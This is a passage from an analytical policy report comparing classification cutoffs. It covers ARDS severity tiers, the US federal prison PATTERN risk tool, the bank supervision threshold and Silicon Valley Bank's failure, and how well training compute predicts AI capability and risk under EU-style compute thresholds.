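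Other hospitals got different results. Agrifoglio, Lopez and colleagues (2013), in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome*, studied 104 patients in a Madrid intensive care unit and found a slightly higher death rate in moderate cases (52.4 percent) than in severe ones (48.8 percent). Two more deaths among the 41 severe cases would have reversed that result, so it is weak evidence that the tiers are in the wrong order. Kamo, Tasaka and colleagues (2019), in *Prognostic values of the Berlin definition criteria, blood lactate level*, note that published studies disagree about how closely the tiers track survival.

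The cutoffs may also need adjusting for altitude. Air is thinner higher up, so a given oxygen ratio may not indicate the same degree of lung damage there as at sea level. *Definition of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome on the Plateau of Xining, Qinghai* compared the Berlin definition with two sets of criteria designed for high altitudes, using patients in Xining, a city on the Qinghai plateau in China. One set excluded 24 patients whom the Berlin definition classed as mild, and all 24 survived intensive care, which suggests that excluding them was sensible. The C-statistic for predicting death was 0.62 with that set, 0.61 with the other and 0.67 with the Berlin definition, but the differences were not statistically significant. The study was too small to show which criteria predict best.

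*A New Global Definition of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Matthay and colleagues, 2024) changed the definition again. It kept the three tiers for patients on ventilators, but added patients who receive high-flow oxygen through the nose and allowed doctors to use a fingertip sensor instead of a blood sample. The change mostly affects who counts as having ARDS. Patients who don't need a ventilator tend to be less ill, so average mortality from ARDS could fall even if treatment stayed the same.

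### The US federal prison risk tool

The First Step Act, a US law passed in 2018, lets many federal prisoners earn credits toward an earlier move out of prison by taking part in approved programs. The amount depends on a risk tool called PATTERN, which scores prisoners on age, criminal record, conduct in prison and several other factors. PATTERN has four scales, one for general reoffending and one for violent reoffending for each sex. Cutoffs divide each scale into minimum, low, medium and high risk.

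The most important boundary is between low and medium. Prisoners below it on both scales earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days of participation instead of 10, and they can generally use their credits to leave prison early, which prisoners above it on either scale usually cannot do.

In January 2022, NPR's *Flaws plague tool meant help low risk federal prisoners win early release* (2022) reported that the Justice Department was trying to reduce racial bias in the tool, and that moving the cutoffs was one option. The department announced new cutoffs that April in its *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022), changing them only on the general scales. It aimed to let more people earn credits, reduce racial and ethnic disparities, and maintain public safety.

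The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives the old cutoffs and their results. Both documents use the same version of the scale and the same people, released from federal prisons in fiscal years 2016 and 2017, so comparing them can isolate the effect of the cutoffs. The outcome was a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years. The table shows the results for men.

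| Tier | Old scores | Reoffended | New scores | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −22 to 11 | 11% | −22 to 5 | 9% |
| Low | 12 to 32 | 30% | 6 to 39 | 33% |
| Medium | 33 to 44 | 53% | 40 to 54 | 63% |
| High | 45 to 109 | 74% | 55 to 109 | 80% |

The department lowered the top of the minimum tier and raised the other two cutoffs. This changed each tier's rate, so the minimum tier looks safer and the other three look more dangerous, although every man's score and record after release are unchanged.

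The share of men in the two lower tiers rose from 44.0 to 55.2 percent. The men who crossed the boundary scored 33 to 39, and the published rates imply that about half of them reoffended. That is close to the rate for all the men released, so the department moved average-risk prisoners into the lower-risk group.

The same rates imply that the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as higher risk fell from about 35 to 24 percent, while the share of reoffenders wrongly classed as lower risk rose from about 21 to 33 percent. The C-statistic for the two-way split barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.71. After the change, the department missed roughly one more reoffender for each false alarm it avoided.

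Most of these people would eventually leave prison under either rule, so the old cutoff would not have prevented every crime counted as a miss. A miss adds harm only if the crime happens because someone left earlier, while a false alarm keeps a person in prison who would not have reoffended. The reports don't estimate either harm, so they cannot show whether the trade between them was worthwhile.

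The violence scale limits the risk to the public because its cutoffs did not change and a man above its low-medium boundary stays in the higher-risk group whatever his general score. This rule alone kept 1.3 percent of the men released in 2016 and 2017 in the higher-risk group under the old general cutoffs, and 4.5 percent of those released in 2019 under the new ones. The share rose because the general cutoff had become more lenient, so more men's classification depended on their violence score. The 11-point increase on the general scale therefore overstates how many men gained credits.

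#### Did the new cutoffs hold up on later releases?

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) applied the new cutoffs to 35,136 men and 5,157 women released in the 2019 fiscal year. This was a temporal validation because the Justice Department had chosen the cutoffs using data on people released earlier.

| Tier | Men, 2016–17 releases | Men, 2019 releases | Women, 2016–17 releases | Women, 2019 releases |
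|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 8.7% | 9.6% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Low | 32.7% | 31.4% | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| Medium | 62.9% | 58.9% | 61.6% | 55.8% |
| High | 80.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

The tiers stayed in the right order and well apart, but rates in the medium and high tiers were three to six points lower than before. One possible reason is that the three years after release included the Covid-19 pandemic, when police may have made fewer arrests. The C-statistic for the men's general scale was 0.775, down from about 0.79 for the earlier releases. The new cutoffs can't have caused that decline, because the reviewers calculated the statistic from the full scores.

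For women, the C-statistic was 0.776, almost the same as for men, but the cutoff produced a very different mix of errors. It put 64 percent of the women who reoffended in the lower-risk group, compared with 30 percent of the men who reoffended. It wrongly put 11 percent of the women who did not reoffend in the higher-risk group, compared with 29 percent of the men who did not. Women's scores are generally lower relative to their cutoffs, and 31 percent of women reoffended, against 47 percent of men. The tiers still mean similar things for both sexes, since about a third of the men and women in the low tier reoffended. A tool can be about equally well calibrated for two groups and still make very different errors in each when their underlying rates differ.

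The scale for violent reoffending by women is less certain. Only 285 of the women were arrested for a new violent offense, including only 18 percent of those in the scale's higher-risk group.

#### Did the new cutoffs reduce racial disparities?

The answer depends on how one measures a disparity. The Justice Department estimated the share of men in the two lower tiers of the general scale for the 2016 and 2017 releases.

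| Group | Old cutoffs | New cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| White | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% |
| Asian | 70.0% | 78.9% |

The department emphasized the ratio between groups. White men had been 1.76 times as likely as Black men to be in the lower-risk group, and the percentages in the table imply that this fell to 1.51. (The department's report gives 1.42, which does not match its own percentages.) The difference in percentage points narrowed much less, from 24.0 to 22.1. Black men had been 1.54 times as likely as white men to be in the higher-risk group, and under the new cutoffs they are 1.64 times as likely. All three comparisons use the same four percentages. More Black men can earn the larger credits than before, which is a gain for them, but it is harder to say that the disparity shrank.

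Moving the cutoffs also could not correct errors in the scores themselves, which overpredicted or underpredicted reoffending for some racial groups. At the same score, Black and Hispanic men reoffended two to three percentage points less often than white men, and Asian men about eight points less often. Native American men reoffended 14 to 15 points more often. For Black women, the scores overpredicted reoffending by six to seven points. The 2024 review still found that the general scales overpredicted risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people.

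The consequences are clearest among women. Of those released in 2019, 26.6 percent of Black women reoffended, compared with 34.2 percent of white women. Yet in the department's estimates from the earlier releases, Black women were less likely than white women to be in the two lower tiers, even with the new cutoffs (79.4 percent compared with 83.7 percent).

The outcome may also be biased. An arrest is not proof of a crime, and if police arrest one group more readily than another for the same behavior, the records will exaggerate that group's reoffending. The Bureau of Prisons has begun working with the University of California, Berkeley, to find out whether it can use convictions instead. Switching to convictions could alter the tool's apparent accuracy and the size of its racial errors.

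#### What the prison reviews leave open

All of these results come from scores that researchers calculated afterward from old records. The people scored had left prison before the Bureau of Prisons began using PATTERN in January 2020, so the tool could not have affected their release dates. This avoids the problem in the cholesterol study, where statins changed the outcome. It also means the reviews can't show what happened after the cutoffs moved. To find out, researchers would have to follow the people who left early because of the change and compare them with similar people who did not.

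Scoring errors also affected people's tiers. When the reviewers corrected mistakes in the data behind an earlier version of the tool, about 11 percent of men and 10 percent of women changed tier. In an internal check in November 2020, the Bureau of Prisons found that more than 20 percent of prisoners had a different tier on file from the one a computer calculated from their records, because staff were filling in the forms by hand. The bureau automated the scoring in 2021. A validation based on computer-calculated scores would have missed the staff's errors, since it tests the rule as written and not as staff applied it.

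The reviewers were not fully independent either. Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, the consultants who reviewed the tool for the department, had also rebuilt the version they tested. In the abstract of their journal article with Gwinn, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (2025), they describe the study as the first external validation of PATTERN. They did not create the original tool, but they tested it in the same prison system, which is a weaker test than using it in another system would be.

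### The bank cutoff and Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress required stricter supervision of bank holding companies (firms that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to meet higher standards for capital and liquidity (cash and assets they can sell quickly) and undergo regular stress tests, which estimate their losses in an imagined crisis. In May 2018, Congress raised the main cutoff to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve keep stricter standards for companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion, but in 2019 the Fed chose to relax many of them.

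The parent company of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $57 billion in assets at the end of 2018 and more than $200 billion three years later. It was above the old cutoff throughout that time and never reached the new one. SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit. On March 9, 2023, the day after the bank announced a large loss on bond sales, customers withdrew $42 billion. They were expected to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

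Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the Fed's own role, which it published that April. Barr blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to control basic risks. He also faulted the Fed's supervisors, who had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was and to make it fix the problems they found. He argued that the looser rules and a change in policy that made supervisors less assertive had contributed to the failure.

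Part of that last argument can be checked, because the review estimated how SVB would have fared under the earlier liquidity rule, which requires banks to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. SVB would have fallen about 9 percent short in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023, so it would have had to hold more liquid assets or explain to supervisors why it didn't. Barr acknowledged that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, but thought they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

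Critics thought Barr blamed the rules too much. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued that the review's evidence pointed to poor management and poor supervision. Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes as Barr's predecessor, denied that they caused the collapse. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that a small group reporting to one board member had done the review quickly, and she called for an independent investigation.

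The critics are right that supervisors already had the power to act. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Stress tests probably would not have exposed the main danger either. The Fed's main crisis scenarios in 2022 and 2023 assumed falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. A bank that holds enough cash for 30 days of heavy withdrawals can also still fail if most of its depositors try to withdraw their money within two days.

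The higher cutoff may still have done harm. Stricter supervision might have changed SVB's behavior years earlier, before it bought so many long-term bonds. The liquidity estimate applies the old rule to the assets SVB held, but SVB would probably have held different assets under that rule.

The cutoff marks companies whose failure could threaten the wider financial system. The government judged SVB's failure dangerous enough to protect all of its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, so by that standard the $250 billion cutoff missed at least one dangerous bank. This one miss is some evidence about where the cutoff should be, but it doesn't show that $50 billion was better, because the lower cutoff also covered many banks that never caused trouble.

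Two other US banks in SVB's size range, $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, failed within two months of it: Signature Bank and First Republic. Their failures are weak evidence against raising the cutoff for holding companies, because neither bank had a holding company and the cutoff would not have covered them before or after 2018. All three banks also relied heavily on uninsured deposits. That shared weakness may explain their failures better than size does, and a cutoff based only on assets would not have measured it.

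## How well does training compute predict capability and risk?

A cutoff on training compute could miss what makes an AI model dangerous, much as the bank cutoff left out uninsured deposits. Predicting harm from compute takes three inferences: that a model trained with more compute is more capable in general; that a more capable model is better at particular dangerous tasks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon; and that a model with such an ability causes more harm. Researchers have studied the first inference closely, the second a little and the third hardly at all.

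### From compute to general capability

Compute predicts capability best when capability means predicting text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with training compute spanning more than eight orders of magnitude. Models trained with more compute had clearly lower loss. The researchers fitted an equation of this form:

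loss = A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

N is the effective number of parameters and D is the effective number of training tokens. "Effective" means that both grow each year in the equation to reflect better training methods. A, B, a and b are constants estimated from the data. The fitted equation explained about 91 percent of the variation in results that the researchers held back from the fitting.

That figure overstates compute's predictive power, because the equation also uses each model's release date and the text on which researchers tested it. The range of eight orders of magnitude is also very wide, and an equation that separates a model from one a million times larger may do badly with two models on either side of 10^25 FLOP.

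Task scores follow compute less closely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores, and 47 percent remained unexplained after accounting for compute, release date and developer.

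On average, ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50 to 69 percent. The researchers also split 122 models from major developers at the median compute. The same tenfold increase would take a model from 50 to 75 percent in the lower-compute half, but only from 50 to 61 percent in the higher-compute half. A legal cutoff falls among the largest models, where compute seems to make less difference to this score.

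Models from the same developer also varied widely in efficiency. After adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as a model at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times as much compute. The EU and California cutoffs differ by only a factor of 10, so a model below both could be more capable than a model above both, even with the efficiency of each within this range.

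Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They took the top-scoring models from the start and end of their study period (Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5) and divided each score into parts due to compute, shared progress, developer and everything else. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the first model's score and 88 percent of the second's. This helps explain how the best score rose over two years, as the top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, but it doesn't mean that a dozen frontier models released in the same month could be ranked by compute. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outsider's estimate, although the main pattern held when the researchers dropped all such estimates.

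Much of the scatter comes from differences in how developers train. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, removed most of those differences by training all the models themselves, with one design and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. They fitted a curve to the smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across 12 tests, the average error was two percentage points, and the largest, on school mathematics problems, was under six. So compute predicts task scores well when nothing else changes. But their largest predicted runs used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/250 of the EU cutoff, and a regulator has to compare companies that all train differently.

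#### Compute as a ceiling

A regulator may care less about a typical model than about the best one somebody could build with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this ceiling from the scores of thousands of models on six tests. The ceiling is the score that 98 percent of models trained with that much compute fall below after developers have finished refining them. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated ceiling was 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 54 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems.

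On four of the six tests, a ceiling fitted to one period's models held for the next period's, with the share of new models below it staying within two points of the intended 98 percent. The ceiling for mathematics kept rising, and the one for following instructions moved somewhat. Among base models, which have had only their initial training, those trained with more compute often scored lower than smaller ones. The ceiling for refined models rose with compute much more consistently. Compute is therefore a better guide to what a model could do after refinement than to what it can do straight after initial training.

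This is useful evidence for a cutoff, but it has limits. Most of the periods were only three months long, and the models were all publicly downloadable, which leaves out many of the most advanced. Knowing the compute also helped less than one might expect. Averaged over all six tests, the ceiling missed its intended coverage by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

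### From general capability to a dangerous one

A model's general ability does not reliably predict how well it performs a particular skill. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute correlates weakly with scores averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict scores on individual tasks. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on difficult mathematics, the efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect the gap grew because some developers had concentrated on mathematics.

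Developers can also add a narrow skill with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model that scored 45 percent on a school mathematics test. Further training on well-chosen synthetic data raised its score to 68 percent, using about 2 percent as much compute as the original training. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80 percent on that test. Smaller models still seem to lack the larger ones' flexibility across subjects. But if a dangerous skill can be taught with as little compute as school mathematics, adding it would barely change a model's compute figure.

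There is less evidence on dangerous skills. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) studied downloadable models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It found that removing safeguards added more dangerous capability in larger models.

This fits the second inference, but the measure is indirect. The researchers multiplied a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity by the share of harmful requests it complied with. A model that gets 70 percent of the questions right and complies with half of the requests scores 0.35. They call this a limited estimate because they knew of no test of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk. Choosing the right answer from four is also far easier than carrying out an attack.

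The study measured size in parameters, which are only one part of training compute. It also compared models within two families, which removes most of the differences between developers (Krajewski and colleagues did this on purpose), so the trend could be much looser across the industry. A multiple-choice science test has a lot in common with a general knowledge test, so some of the result may repeat the first inference, that bigger models know more.

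### From a dangerous ability to harm

Whether an ability leads to harm depends heavily on the world outside the model. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists several influences, including how many people want to misuse AI and have the means, whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Training compute measures none of these. Two identical models could cause very different amounts of harm if one company sold access to millions of people and another used its model only for internal research.

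For accidents, it is unclear even whether more training compute raises or lowers the risk. People rely more on capable models and use them for more important work, so each failure matters more. But capable models may also be more accurate and harder to trick, and so fail less often. Heim and Koessler consider it impossible to say which effect is larger, because the data do not exist. Incident records might eventually help, but they have serious gaps.

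The three links weaken each other when they form a chain. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between compute and general capability, 0.7 between general capability and a dangerous ability, and 0.3 between that ability and harm. These numbers are invented. If the relationships are linear and each step works only through the one before, the correlation between compute and harm is the product:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.17

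Squaring this product gives the share of the variation in harm that compute would explain, about 3 percent. Better evidence on the first link could not raise the product much, because even a perfect first link would bring it to only 0.21.

### Why the relationship drifts

The links also change over time, and the first one changes fastest because training methods keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or yearly factors of 6.3 to 1.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability scale, gives a central estimate of about 6 for the yearly factor.

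Some estimates are far higher. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could reach a low score of 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. The training compute such a model needed fell 50-fold during their study among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If the larger drop took the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, it averaged about 60-fold a year.

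The estimates differ partly because the lower ones describe average progress, while the highest compares the most efficient small models of different years at an easy task. The highest estimate may also leave out some of the compute. The major developers' record-holder at the end of the study was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model and retraining the smaller version to imitate the original. The study's compute figure for it, about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, probably covers only the retraining. The EU's guidelines also exclude a parent model's compute.

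A single yearly rate can also mislead because, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), progress comes in jumps and depends on scale. The switch from older networks to the transformer, the design used in today's language models, accounts for 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute. Total gains were much smaller at very small scales. The data from Mertens and colleagues also look uneven. Shared progress raised efficiency about 7.5-fold between the first and last thirds of their period, but almost all of the increase came before the middle third. A rate measured on small models, or over one year of unusually fast progress, may therefore be wrong for models near 10^25 FLOP.

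The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to a fixed cutoff. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after two years a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is as capable as one trained at the start with

10^25 × r^2 FLOP

The table applies this to three rates. The third column converts the gain into a test score for a model that would have scored 50 percent at the start, using the average slope from Mertens and colleagues. The last column gives the cutoff that would correspond to the original level of capability.

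| Yearly efficiency gain | Equivalent compute at the start | Test score after two years | Cutoff for the original capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^25 | 68% | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^26 | 77% | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^28 | 94% | 2.8 × 10^21 |

With the flatter slope found among large models, the scores would be 61, 67 and 84 percent. At the middle rate, a cutoff that tracked a fixed capability would fall in two years to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the level at which the EU begins to treat a model as general-purpose. The bottom row is probably unrealistic for advanced models, because it applies a rate found at a low score to a much higher score.

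These figures matter most if the cutoff is meant to mark a fixed level of danger. The EU's systemic-risk tier instead covers models that match the most advanced ones, and those keep getting bigger. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, so after two years the largest models would use 16 times as much. A new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then be more capable than earlier models trained with the same compute, but further behind the most advanced models.

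#### Compute that the figure leaves out

Developers now spend more compute than they used to on training models after the initial phase, known as pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B used about 1 percent as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason step by step, later training took about 20 percent of the total compute. Studies that Heim and Koessler cite found that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times would.

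Users can also improve results by letting a model do more work on each question. Krajewski and colleagues gave their models several attempts at programming problems and counted a success if any attempt worked. The success rate rose predictably with the number of attempts, although the training compute stayed the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute cutoffs and finds that none of them bases duties on the compute used to run a model. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis because they had no data on that compute. When they added 10 such models, compute remained the largest influence on frontier progress, but its influence was smaller than in the main analysis.

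Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, says OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than the company's earlier and less capable GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published either figure, but if this estimate is right, a compute cutoff set between the two would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one.

### The dispute over compute as a filter

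Researchers were already arguing about compute cutoffs before most of this evidence appeared. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the language model company Cohere, made the best-known case against them in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that "compute thresholds as currently implemented are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly, and policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also pointed out that no model then in use met the 10^26 cutoff in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. The order therefore focused on risks that future models might pose rather than harms from existing ones.

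Heim and Koessler replied to her the same year. They agree that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, but argue that it can still be a good first filter. Capability tests are more informative but can't be run until a model exists. They therefore propose that regulators use compute to decide which models to examine, and use the examination to decide what safeguards those models need. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out a full risk assessment only after finding that a pollutant exceeds a set concentration.

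Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, recommends cutoffs that change over time, clearer rules for counting compute, and other measures alongside or in place of compute. Heim and Koessler also want regular updates and additional measures, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a bad predictor of risk is still useful as a starting point.

Later evidence supports parts of both positions. Hooker was right about the speed of change. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning used so little. DeepSeek's R1 appeared within a year and weakened that reason. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, described the correlation between pre-training compute and capability as weaker than before, and added that their recommendations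 would probably have been different a year earlier.

However, the ceilings measured by Zhang and colleagues support using compute as a filter. If models below a given level of compute almost never reach a worrying score, a regulator can reasonably examine them less closely. Heim and Koessler also argue that developers can't easily evade a compute cutoff, because training with less compute usually produces a weaker model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that current rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that distillation or splitting up a training run could keep a model under the cutoff.

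Researchers still disagree about compute cutoffs. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support them if governments design them well, some want to avoid them, and some would use them only together with measures closer to the actual risk. The studies published since 2024 can't resolve this disagreement, because nearly all of them measure capability, and Hooker's main objection was about risk.

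### Which errors count against a filter

A filter can be useful even if it correlates only weakly with harm. Suppose only one of 1,000 models is dangerous, and a compute cutoff flags 50 models including that one. The correlation between being above the cutoff and being dangerous is about 0.14, even lower than in the invented chain above. Yet the regulator can examine 50 models instead of 1,000 without leaving out the dangerous one.

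Ranking errors matter only when they put a model on the wrong side of the cutoff. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 were probably both trained with well over 10^25 FLOP, in which case the EU's filter covers both and their order doesn't matter. The same reversal close to the cutoff would be a serious error.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what passing the cutoff triggers. By the formula for the threshold probability, if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary brief check, any model with a risk above 0.1 percent is worth checking. If passing the cutoff instead brings duties 50 times as burdensome as the check, the threshold rises to almost 5 percent. Heim and Koessler likewise conclude that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome requirements. They think the EU largely follows this principle. But the EU's systemic-risk tier brings a full set of duties, not only an examination, so false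 alarms are a bigger drawback for its cutoff than for one that triggers only a duty to notify. They also become more common if the cutoff stays fixed, because more models pass it each year.

Missing a dangerous model is the most serious error. The Commission can add models from below the cutoff, but only if it notices them. To estimate how many dangerous models a compute cutoff misses, researchers should study the most efficient models just below it, since an average over all models is a poor guide to them. Zhang and colleagues' ceilings are a good start, but they are defined so that about 2 percent of models score above them. If 500 models lie below a cutoff, about 10 would score above the ceilings, and those are the most important to test.

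## What would raising the EU's compute cutoff do?

In their 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the cutoff for the EU's systemic-risk tier from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The effect would depend on which models lie between the two values, since only those would leave the tier, and on how quickly developers are training models above 10^26 FLOP.

### Reasons to raise the cutoff and reasons to lower it

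Erben and colleagues think the present cutoff covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the regulator to spend its limited staff time on the few models at the frontier. They add that a model that was dangerous when it came out may be less so a few years later, once people have built defenses against it, sometimes with the help of other AI models.

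More efficient training is a reason to lower the cutoff, but the researchers would do so only as a last resort because it would also bring in many older models. If efficiency improved faster than training runs grew, they think the law might need a second condition, such as a model's development date, to keep older models out. They would rather deal with capable models trained with relatively little compute by other means, and the Commission can already add individual models that fall below the cutoff.

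The report's claim about older models is almost true by definition if the tier is only for models that match the most advanced ones, since a model from 2023 no longer does. The report offers little evidence on the separate question of whether older models are safe. It does sensibly suggest that the cutoff is probably too low if evaluations of the models in the tier keep finding little risk. The Commission has had little time to check this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission would gain the power on 2 August 2026 to demand access to frontier models.

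The staffing argument is easier to examine. Stan put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people, which is small if they have to study dozens of models closely. But we can't estimate how many models 36 people could evaluate without knowing how long one evaluation takes, and Erben and colleagues list the regulator's capacity among their open questions. They were also uncertain how many models there would be, with projections of the number above 10^25 FLOP ranging from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

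### How many models would each cutoff cover?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a narrower forecast, made by estimating how much compute the world will have for AI and dividing it among models of different sizes.

They first estimated the growth in total compute used for AI. A projection based on chip supply and data center construction gave 3.4-fold a year, while historical data on training gave 6.3-fold. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, a choice they call subjective, and got about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that developers would spend 40 percent of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

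To divide the training compute among models, the researchers looked at how developers had used it from 2017 to 2023. For every tenfold increase in model size, developers had used about 8 to 13 times as much compute in total. At the middle of that range, about 90 percent of training compute goes to models within a factor of 10 of the year's largest. The researchers also had to guess the largest model's share, so they varied it between 5 and 50 percent. If that share is small, many developers can train models near that size. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values.

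The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

On these medians, raising the cutoff tenfold would delay the growth in the number of covered models by about two years. The higher cutoff would cover 24 models at the end of 2026, close to the 23 that the current one covered at the end of 2024. The figures are also close for 2027 and 2025 (47 and 45) and for 2028 and 2026 (81 and 77). Erben and colleagues want the tier to hold the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but by this forecast a cutoff of 10^26 would cover more than 20 before the end of 2026. They expect further increases in the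 cutoff and suggest reviewing it twice a year.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by comparing its predictions for 2020 to 2023 with the real number of models above 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Every real count fell within the 90 percent interval, but this is limited support because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which include all four years. At 10^25 FLOP, only 2023 is informative, because no model had passed that level before then. Four did that year, exactly the median prediction. No model passed 10^26 in those years, so the check provides no evidence about the forecast for the proposed cutoff.

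The forecast for 2024 is a slightly better test, since the researchers did not use that year's data for fitting. They predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI counted 24. But they set the size of the year's largest model to its estimated value, which made the prediction easier.

The forecast may be too low because it relies on Epoch's database of notable models. A model qualifies only if it is highly cited, expensive, widely used, historically important or among the best at something. Models far below the frontier are the most likely to be missing. By 2028 a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will be small, so the forecast probably undercounts models above the current cutoff more than it undercounts models above 10^26. If so, raising the cutoff would remove more models than the table shows. On the other hand, the counts include models that developers may never offer in the EU.

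Epoch AI forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts extend trends in Epoch's data, so errors in that data could affect both.

### Cutoffs tied to the largest model

A fixed cutoff covers more models every year, so some researchers have considered one that rises with the compute used to train the largest models. At the start of each quarter, for example, a regulator could identify the existing model trained with the most compute. Any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute would enter the tier.

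Kumar and Manning's forecasts for the two kinds of cutoff can't be compared directly, because the fixed-cutoff figures are running totals and the relative-cutoff figures count only one year's new models. Subtracting each year's median fixed-cutoff total from the next year's gives roughly the number of new models per year, which can be compared with the relative-cutoff figures.

| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of 10 of the largest |
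|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

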